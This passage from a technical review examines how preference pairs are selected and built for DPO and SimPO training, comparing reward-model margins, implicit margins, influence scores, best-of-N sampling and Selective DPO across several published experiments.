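The reward model also assigned the labels in this dataset, so R is never negative. The absolute values therefore change only the scores of contradicted pairs, lowering each by twice the size of its implicit margin. In effect, they treat firm disagreement with a label as firm agreement. This works well when the label is wrong. But if the language model firmly preferred "418" to "408", that pair would also get a low score, even though the model could learn a lot from it.

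To check the labels, Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs with each version of the score and had GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels when the score used absolute values. They did not run training experiments with the version without absolute values, so it is unclear whether avoiding wrong labels outweighs losing useful corrections.

Alignment potential penalises the strongly contradicted pairs that Qi and colleagues' signed ranking puts first.

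### Training on the top 40%

Huang and colleagues tested the score on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model had its own dataset, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained on them with SimPO.

Alignment potential gave the best results for both models. Compared with a random 40% of the data, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs only for large reward-model margins, or only for small implicit margins, also helped, but less. Since both were tested on the same data and models, this is good evidence that the opposing rules can both work. Alignment potential also did best with labels from a different reward model, PairRM, and when DPO replaced SimPO.

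In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared the score with reward-model margins on newly generated data. They had the model rewrite 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into new ones and answer each new prompt five times. The answers ArmoRM rated best and worst formed a pair. They added 10,000 of these pairs to the original data, selected either by the score or by reward-model margin. As a baseline, they instead added unselected pairs from 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

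| Model and loss | More UltraFeedback prompts | New pairs, largest reward-model margins | New pairs, highest alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 42.7% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 35.8% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 62.6% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Taking the implicit margin into account added nearly 3 points for Llama but less than 1 point for Gemma, a gain within the noise. With DPO, the new pairs were barely better than additional UltraFeedback prompts, even when selected by alignment potential.

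Small implicit margins may help partly by limiting damage to the model's other abilities. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) calculate margins from the same average log-probabilities. They argue that a large positive margin leaves little to learn, while a large negative one forces the model to overturn something deeply learned, and that both lead it to forget other skills.

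They grouped the pairs by a risk score that rises as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. The drop in general benchmark scores grew from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth-lowest. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose by 3.33 points in both of those groups and by slightly more in the two between them. These results support the claim about forgetting, but they don't suggest that small-margin pairs teach more about preferences.

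### How much weight each margin gets

Reward-model scores and log-probabilities have different scales, so Huang and colleagues divide each absolute margin by its standard deviation across the dataset. A parameter α then sets the weight of the implicit margin:

score = |R| / SD(|R|) − α |m| / SD(|m|)

As α approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the reward-model margin. When α is very large, it depends almost entirely on the implicit margin. Suppose pair A has a reward-model margin of 3 standard deviations and an implicit margin of 1.5, while pair B has margins of 1.5 and 0.5. With α = 1, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0. With α = 2.5, A scores −0.75 and B scores 0.25, so B now ranks higher.

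Huang and colleagues considered five values of α from 0.25 to 5. They used 1 or 2.5 in the top-40% experiments, depending on the dataset. For the generated data they used 2.5 for Gemma and 5 for Llama, and in a test of larger datasets, 0.5. The theory does not determine α, and they list the need to tune it as a limitation. If they picked α by benchmark performance, the combined score also had an advantage, because they could choose the best of several versions of it but had only one version of each single-margin rule.

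### Faster convergence if the true reward is known

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pair with the largest |R − m| at each step reaches a given error in less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. Their proof takes R to be the true margin rather than a reward model's estimate.

The proof tracks the error in each response's implicit reward. With the best possible learning rate, training on a pair replaces both responses' errors with their average. Only differences between rewards matter, so training is complete when all the errors are equal, and their variance measures how much is left to correct. Suppose four responses have errors of −3, −1, 1 and 3, with a variance of 5. Training on the responses with errors of −3 and 3 sets both errors to zero and reduces the variance to 0.5. Training on a random pair leaves an average variance of 3.3. In simulations with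 ten responses per prompt, choosing the pair with the largest gap was about six times as fast as choosing at random.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know the true reward of every response to pick the pairs, which would make preference labels largely unnecessary. Each update uses the exact probability that raters prefer one response, so individual labels add no noise. Each response also has its own parameter, so learning about one response doesn't help the model learn about another.

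The theorem also covers |R − m| rather than alignment potential, and the two measures differ most on contradicted pairs. If we treat the reward model's score as the true reward, the Zulu pair has a gap of 11.7, so the theorem's sampler would pick it early. The proof therefore supports training on contradicted pairs when their labels are right, and selecting by alignment potential would miss those pairs.

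Other assumptions lead to different advice. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs that have large margins and are consistent with the current model.

### Estimating a pair's effect on held-out loss

Margins are an indirect measure of how useful a pair is for training. Zhang and colleagues try to estimate this usefulness directly, as the change in loss on a separate validation set that training on the pair would cause. Measuring this exactly would require training the model with and without each pair, so they use a gradient-based approximation.

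A training step moves the parameters a small distance against the pair's gradient. The resulting fall in validation loss is roughly the size of the step times the dot product of two gradients:

influence = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

Suppose a model has two parameters and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 3, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the validation loss by about 0.03. A pair with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of −2, and the same step raises the loss by about 0.02. The standard formula also accounts for the curvature of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues leave the curvature out because it takes too much computation for a language model.

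In the experiment that split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence, the middle third worked best for both small models tested. Training on the highest third eventually raised the loss on held-out pairs, even though their average margin kept growing. This can happen when some margins grow very wide while others shrink. Two pairs that each have a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If their margins change to 5 and −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.66.

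Zhang and colleagues suggest that high influence is unreliable because validation labels contain errors. Their proof shows that these errors make influence estimates less accurate, but the highest-scoring pairs would normally still be the most useful on average. Overfitting is a more convincing explanation, especially since the models had already trained on all 5,000 pairs before continuing on a third of them. The evidence is also limited because the test set contained only 300 pairs.

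The middle of the influence ranking can include pairs with large positive margins, which the model has already learned. DPO gives these pairs little weight, so their gradients are small and their influence is close to zero.

### Two cheaper scores

Calculating influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The two scores that Zhang and colleagues use instead, the implicit margin and a loss difference, together take about five minutes. The second is

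loss difference = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on the validation set

This has the same form as the score in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, but Zhang and colleagues keep the middle of the ranking instead of the top. The loss difference is approximately proportional to influence if the second model is one small training step on the validation data away from the current model. In practice the second model trains for much longer, but on a small Qwen model the loss difference still had a correlation of 0.77 with influence.

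After one epoch of training, the combined rule and the exact influence rule agreed on about 77% of the pairs they selected. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because both rules keep much of the data. After five epochs, the implicit margin had only a 0.06 correlation with influence on the Llama model, yet the pairs it selected still had a 55% overlap with those selected by influence. Training results are a better test than overlap. On Pythia 410M, the smallest model in the main experiments, training on the pairs selected by exact influence gave a win rate of 85.4% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 86.1% for the combined rule and 75.3% for all the data.

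The next table shows each DPO-trained model's win rate against its starting point on the same prompts. The combined rule kept 52% to 64% of the pairs, and the random and reward-model selections were the same size. The rules that used one of the scores that take less compute kept 70% to 80%, so they removed only the extremes.

| Model | All pairs | Random | Largest reward-model margins | Middle implicit margins | Middle loss differences | Middle of both |
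|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 74.8% | 82.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4% | 61.5% | 64.2% | 61.7% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 70.5% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.9% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 75.3% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% |

For the two largest models, selecting pairs by implicit margin alone worked no better than using all the data. Selecting by loss difference or reward-model margin helped every model, and both measures add outside information about which preferences are worth learning. This fits the view that a model's own margin is most useful alongside a measure of the target.

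The combined rule did best in every row, but the comparison may overstate its advantage over reward-model margins. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done as well. The loss difference also relies on about 12,000 labelled validation pairs, but the extra data alone do not explain the gain, since adding those pairs to the Llama model's training data lowered its win rate to 75.2%.

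Zhang and colleagues also compared their rule with alignment potential and other selection methods on two models. On average, their rule's win rate was 2.6% higher than the best competing method's. On Llama it was 6.5% higher, which implies that it was slightly lower on the other model.

### The same pair, a different model

Unlike its reward-model margin, a pair's implicit margin depends on the language model being trained. In the invented example, the arithmetic pair has an alignment potential of 2.9 for a model that cannot multiply, but only 0.5 for a model whose implicit margin in favour of "408" is already 2.5. Alignment potential also changes during training. Once the first model has learned to multiply, it can learn little more from the pair, so a ranking made before training gradually goes out of date.

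This may explain why Deng and colleagues got good results from pairs with large implicit margins, which they measured with a separate, already trained copy of the model. A large margin under that copy shows that the label fits the rest of the data, but the new model starts without that training and may still have to learn the preference.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a pair that helps one model may harm another. They cite the limited overlap between the pairs selected for different models, and the uneven results of selecting pairs by the gap between their GPT-4 ratings. Compared with training on the full dataset, selecting pairs this way raised Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts by 3.0 points and Qwen's by only 0.8. On Vicuna-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, it raised Llama's by 6.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 10. But Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions,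 so each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

These results show that the benefit of a selection rule varies between models, but they are weaker evidence that the same pair can help one model and harm another. A more direct test would train Llama and Qwen on the pairs selected for each other. If the value of a pair depends strongly on the model, each model should do clearly better with its own selection.

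## How building pairs from many samples changes the margin and response quality together

The selection rules described so far choose which pairs to keep from an existing set. Many developers instead build their own pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt from the model they are about to train. This lets them set the margin directly, but widening it also changes the quality of the responses the model learns from.

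### Pairing the best response with the worst

Usually, a reward model or judge model scores every sampled response, and the developer marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure with four samples per prompt, most of them rated from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop the model from learning a preference for length.

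Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. More samples widen the margin and also change which responses end up in the pair:

| Samples | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average margin | Chosen responses from the middle half of the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 | 24% |
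| 20 | 1.87 | −1.87 | 3.73 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 | Practically none |

Training on pairs built from two samples compares ordinary responses with each other, while training on pairs built from 200 compares a response better than 99.5% of what the model writes with one worse than 99.5% of it.

Pukdee and colleagues, in their paper on best-of-N data, derive what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs like these. The result is simplest if the chosen and rejected responses come from separate batches of N samples. The fitted reward of a response is then the logarithm of its chance of being the best in a batch divided by its chance of being the worst. For a response that beats a share F of the model's other responses, this works out, up to a constant, as

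fitted reward = (N − 1) log[F / (1 − F)]

A response that beats half the others has a fitted reward of 0. One that beats 75% of them has a fitted reward of 1.1 when each pair is built from two samples, and the same response has a fitted reward of 4.4 with five. Larger rewards act like a smaller β, so using more samples moves the language model further from its reference model unless the developer raises β.

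Wide margins make the order of responses easier to learn, but drawing more samples also reduces connectivity, the coverage of differences that matter in the test, because hardly any comparisons then involve middling responses. The best number of samples therefore depends on how many labelled pairs are available. In one synthetic experiment, larger batches of samples gave more accurate reward models when pairs were scarce, but with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 points higher with batches of two than with batches of eight.

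On UltraFeedback prompts with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, larger batches again helped when pairs were scarce. With more pairs, smaller batches matched their accuracy but never exceeded it. Training on 2,048 pairs from batches of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from batches of two. The larger batches needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses.

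Under the formula, two responses get a wide fitted margin if many samples fall between them in quality, so the quality of the sampled responses also matters. On a safety dataset, where the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest improvement by sampling more low-scoring responses. Sampling more high-scoring ones made the reward model substantially less accurate.

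### Twenty-one pairings from 200 samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the limits of pairing the best response with the worst. They used DPO to train two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B: a base model that they had already fine-tuned on conversations, and a publicly released instruction-tuned model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses.

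None of the four models improved steadily as the number of samples increased. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the instruction-tuned Llama model, which scored 23.8% before training.

| Samples per prompt | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, best against worst | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Xiao and colleagues then took 200 samples per prompt and picked out seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each pairing, which produced 84 models.

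The instruction-tuned Llama model reached its highest win rate, 48.18%, when trained on pairs of one response two standard deviations above the mean and one two standard deviations below. That was about 3 points higher than when each pair consisted of the best and worst of five samples. Narrower pairs, with one response two standard deviations above the mean and the other one above, gave a win rate of only 34.63%.

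In this result, the best-performing pairs have a very clear gap by ordinary standards. Two random samples from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, and only about one random pair in 200 differs by four or more. Some papers cite the result as evidence for "moderate" margins, but the margin is moderate only compared with the gap between the best and worst of 200 samples.

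Repeating this with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in more detail. The highest and lowest of 400 normally distributed scores lie about three standard deviations from the mean.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
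| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above | 28.4% | – |

When the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, any rejected response from the mean down to two standard deviations below it works about equally well, given that each win rate in the table has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. Performance drops only when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the worst of the batch. The table therefore supports a looser rule than that of Xiao and colleagues, who conclude that taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean is crucial.

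Their recommended recipe also relies on this looser rule. It pairs the best of n samples with the worst of five, as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. But the worst of five normal scores averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe still worked, with win rates rising for all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama model after 100.

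Xiao and colleagues' method, which uses 400 samples, gains little over a well-tuned five-sample recipe. It reached a win rate of 49.1%. On the same Llama model, the paper that introduced SimPO reported 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, both with five samples.

### What the training loss shows

Xiao and colleagues use the training loss to explain both drops. They compared six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as chosen. When the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, the loss barely fell. They interpret this as underfitting, because the model cannot find a consistent difference between two very good answers. The loss fell furthest when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, but this dataset produced worse models than datasets with slightly narrower gaps, so they suspect overfitting.

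The theoretical argument for overfitting is that the gap between the best and worst scores keeps growing with the number of samples, so the loss saturates and the pairs stop providing a useful signal. However, the argument uses the reward-model margin in a formula that depends on the implicit margin, which starts at zero for every pair.

The win rates also suggest that the harm comes from the lowest-scoring response itself rather than the width of the gap. If the scores are symmetric, pairing the highest response with one two standard deviations below the mean gives the same gap as pairing the lowest with one two standard deviations above it. Yet the first pairing gave a win rate of 49.1% and the second 39.4%. The worst of 400 samples may have an obvious fault, such as breaking off halfway or switching language. A model can learn to avoid such faults quickly, which would lower the loss without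 teaching it much about ordinary answers. Xiao and colleagues do not describe these responses, so this explanation remains untested. Loss on held-out pairs would also be better evidence of overfitting than training loss.

### Separating the gap from the quality of the chosen response

A developer can widen the gap between the two egg timings by replacing the chosen response with a better one, such as one with separate times for small and large eggs. The developer can also keep the chosen response and replace the rejected timing with the remark about protein. Both changes increase the margin, but only the first shows the model a better answer. When more samples raise the best score and lower the worst, both changes happen together.

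To separate the effects of margin and response quality, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then held one side of the preference pair fixed and varied the other. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations, and the responses came from several models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with no prior preference training. The table gives the trained model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

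| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. On both datasets, pairing the best response with the second best also gave a better model than pairing the second best with the worst, even though the best and second best are adjacent in the ranking. The win rate on UltraFeedback rose at every step as the rejected response got worse, so the rejected response's quality seems to have a small effect there, although Pan and colleagues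 say it has no consistent effect.

A second experiment on UltraFeedback controlled the size of the gap more precisely. When the gap stayed about the same and the chosen responses improved by 2 to 3 points on the reward model's scale, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses stayed identical and worse rejected responses widened the gap, it rose by much less:

| Average score of chosen responses | Narrower gap | Win rate | Wider gap | Win rate |
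|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 4.51 | 29.2% |

Neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. In the second row, the gap more than tripled for a gain of 0.8 points.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether training requires rejected responses. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone with a version of DPO that draws its rejected responses from the model as it trains. On UltraFeedback, supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8% and DPO reached 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%.

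This similarity is expected mathematically. When β is small, implicit margins stay near zero and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. Lowering the probability of responses the model has just sampled has no net effect on average, because the more often a response is sampled, the smaller the relative change it needs. This leaves only the push towards the chosen responses.

### When the gap still matters

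Xiao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. With the highest of 400 samples as the chosen response every time, changing only the rejected response moved the win rate between 28.4% and 49.1%. Nor did better chosen responses help much when the gap was narrow. In three of their datasets, the gap averages about one standard deviation:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
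| Better of 2 | Worse of 2 | 31.9% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 1 SD above | 35.2% |
| Highest of 400 | 2 SD above | 28.4% |

The dataset with the best chosen responses produced the worst model, though the comparison is rough because the gap between two random samples varies from prompt to prompt.

The source of the responses could explain the difference. Pan and colleagues trained a fairly weak model on answers that came partly from stronger ones, so it could improve by imitating the chosen responses, whatever the rejected ones were. Xiao and colleagues sampled both responses from the model being trained. Such a model can already write the chosen response and has to learn what makes it better by comparing it with the rejected one. If both responses are excellent, the model learns little from the comparison, and training pushes it away from one of its own best answers. Nobody has tested this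 explanation by running both experiments on the same model.

The two studies conflict less over very bad rejected responses. Pan and colleagues got their best results when they rejected the worst response, but they chose it from a small pool, so it was comparable to the lowest-scoring of five or ten samples. Xiao and colleagues also got good results in that range, and their results got worse only when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring of dozens or hundreds.

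A cleaner test of these claims keeps the prompts and chosen responses fixed and changes only the rejected responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses this design for small models that learn from a larger model's verified answers, with the same starting point and training schedule in every run.

### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Widening the gap can also add differences that are irrelevant to quality, such as tone or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose choosing pairs by how much of the total difference is useful:

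score = [σ(reward-model margin) − 0.5] / (edit distance + probability difference + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The probability difference is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have equal margins, the pair with more similar responses scores higher.

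One study sampled five responses per prompt and compared choosing the highest-scoring pair with the usual choice of the best and worst responses. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on its own responses, the new rule cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the average reward-model margin by 15%. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the win rate stayed at 22.4%. When the responses came from a Mistral model instead, the win rate rose by about 2 points for both models.

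The individual gains are close to the noise, but they suggest that a somewhat narrower margin does no harm when the pair also contains fewer irrelevant differences. Some margin is still necessary. When Huang and Goyal removed it from the score and chose the most similar responses, the Llama 2 model's win rate fell to 14.8%, barely above the 12.6% it had before training. This fits the earlier calculation that, with clean labels, a pair with no important differences provides almost no training signal.

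### Raising the required margin

Developers can also set a minimum margin and keep every pair that exceeds it. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tests this with Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats DPO over several rounds with new samples from the current model. GPT-4o rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, along with an answer of its own, on a scale from 0 to 6. Only responses rated at least 5 could be the preferred response in a pair. The paper varied the required margin from one to five points and trained for three rounds at each setting. The win rates are length-controlled, and GPT-4o was both the opponent and the judge.

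| Required margin | Pairs selected | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The highest and lowest win rates differ by only 2.4 points. Each setting had a single training run, so this difference could easily be due to chance, and the apparent peak at a margin of three is weak evidence that moderate gaps work best.

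The sweep changed the margin, the number of pairs and the quality of the rejected responses at the same time. Chosen responses already had to score 5 or 6, so a stricter margin could widen the gap almost entirely by selecting worse rejected responses. Pan and colleagues found that using worse rejected responses has little effect, and the flat win rates are consistent with their result.

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, yet the model did not get worse. The model may have learned much more from each wide-margin pair than from each narrow one, or a couple of thousand pairs of any kind may have been enough. Training on 1,815 random pairs from the margin-one set would distinguish between these explanations, but the sweep did not include that run.

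A separate experiment varied the number of samples per prompt from one to seven. Win rates stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. This does not contradict the gains that Xiao and colleagues saw between two and five samples, because this experiment kept all pairs above a fixed margin instead of pairing only the best and worst responses. Extra samples therefore added pairs without making them more extreme. Chosen responses scored about 5.8 to 5.9 on average in every setting, and rejected ones about 3.4.

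### Largest and smallest gaps in image generation

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, compared large and small margins for training text-to-image models. They generated four images per prompt, enough to form six pairs, and scored each image with a reward model. They then used DPO to train one model on all six pairs, one on only the pair with the largest margin, and one on only the pair with the smallest. The largest margins gave the fastest improvement and the best final model, the smallest gave the slowest improvement, and using all six pairs fell in between.

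Chen and colleagues give the example of four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first is clearly the best, but DPO treats the 0.02-point difference between the last two as an equally real preference. Such small differences may be just noise in the reward model's scores. Training on only the largest-margin pairs gave better results than training on the full set, with a sixth of the data, so the small-margin pairs seem to have hurt training overall.

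Comparing the largest-margin pair with the smallest-margin pair has the same confound as best-against-worst pairing. The largest-margin pair always has the best of the four images as its chosen image, while the smallest-margin pair usually doesn't include that image. Pairing the best image with the second best, and then with the worst, would show how much of the advantage comes from the gap.

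## Whether hard pairs still hurt when their labels are right

Small-margin pairs gave poor results in several of the experiments described so far, and bad labels could explain most of those results. If labels are the whole problem, a developer with reliable labels should prefer small-margin pairs, as the theory of clean labels suggests. But a correctly labelled pair may also be too hard for a particular model, and then better labels would not help. Gao and colleagues argue that this happens. Wibisono and colleagues exclude label errors from the comparison by assuming a perfect reward model.

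### An order that barely changes between runs

Gao and colleagues first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They took 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and recorded the training step after which each pair's implicit margin stayed above 0.4. They did this in 40 DPO runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order, whichever subset they trained on.

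This consistency does not show that the late pairs are labeled correctly. All 40 runs used the same labels, so a mislabeled pair contradicted the rest of the data in every run, and every model would learn it late or not at all.

The paper's examples are more revealing. They come from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small and fairly clean dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and are ranked by validation loss for Mistral 7B.

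| Place in the ranking | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Put the missing spaces into a sentence | The sentence with spaces | Babble in the voice of an excited toddler |
| About 60% of the way up | Add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, without commentary | The correct sum | A wrong sum, with commentary |
| Hardest | Punctuate a travel headline | The headline, then a long description of the region that nobody asked for | The headline alone |

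In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is in the toddler's voice. In one of the hardest pairs, the chosen response is a gushing answer in a similar voice, and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the other pairs to avoid this style will have a high loss on that pair. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely mislabelled. Around the 60% mark, the labels look right and the tasks need arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Nine printed examples are limited evidence, but they suggest that validation loss reflects real difficulty in the middle of the ranking and doubtful labels at the top.

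### Training on the easier half

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used four models that had been fine-tuned on conversations but not yet trained on preferences: Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model with DPO on UltraFeedback and on the Argilla data in three ways. One run took the pairs in random order, and another took them from easy to difficult. The third used only the easiest pairs, in random order (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla data).

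On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on only the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order. The researchers tuned the learning rate for the random-order runs and reused it for the others, which if anything favoured random order.

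Their method, Selective DPO, ranks the pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest ones (the kind Qi and colleagues discard) and trains on them from easiest to hardest. The table gives results for UltraFeedback, where Selective DPO kept half the pairs. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and WPO is a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights.

| Method | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, raw win rate | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
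|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
| WPO | 24.4% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO beat DPO by 9 to 16 points in raw win rate. After correction for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The paper lists the method's tendency towards longer answers as a limitation. On Qwen and Gemma, Selective DPO beat SimPO and WPO on raw win rate but was about level with them on length-controlled win rate.

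The comparison with DPO is also less direct than it looks in the table. The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO and were not rerun alongside Selective DPO. The researchers chose to keep half the data after measuring win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

Those earlier measurements used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, as did all the experiments on ordering, label flipping and model size. These experiments use a raw win rate, so some of the apparent harm from difficult pairs could come from a change in length or style that ArmoRM scores lower. This probably doesn't explain all of the harm, because the scores in the table come from GPT-4-based judges.

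Keeping too few pairs also lowered the win rate, probably because a model can get the easiest pairs right by avoiding baby talk and learn little else. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest reward-model margins.

Discarding the harder half of the pairs lowered maths scores. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. When Selective DPO kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score was 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that many of the discarded pairs involve mathematics, and that the model often gave correct answers in a chatty style that broke the required format. Llama lost 6 points relative to DPO, while Gemma and Qwen lost 1 to 2. For Mistral at least, the pairs between the 50% and 60%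 marks were useful, so "too difficult" partly means "not helpful for producing the kind of answer that scores well on AlpacaEval".

### What the flipping test can detect

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the harm by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and training Mistral again. The win rate still fell when training reached these pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the primary cause.

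How much this rules out depends on the share of wrong labels, w, among the flipped pairs. Early in DPO every pair has a weight of about 0.5. Correct labels push the model towards the better response and wrong ones push it away, so the average push is

0.5(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.5 − w

Flipping every label reverses the sign.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Average push, original labels | Average push, flipped labels |
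|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 35% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Flipping the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. The test is good evidence against that, but it can't distinguish correct labels from labels that are close to random. If exactly half are wrong, the original and flipped labels are both noise, and training on either would do harm.

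The test could also fail if the hardest pairs were mostly mislabelled. Suppose 80% of the labels are wrong in the hardest tenth of the dataset, and 20% in the next three tenths. Then 35% of the labels in the hardest 40% were wrong to begin with, and flipping all of them leaves 65% wrong. The printed examples fit this explanation quite well, and flipping only the hardest tenth would test it. It would also be useful to replace the labels of the hardest 40% with random ones. If the win rate stayed the same, the original labels provided no useful training signal.

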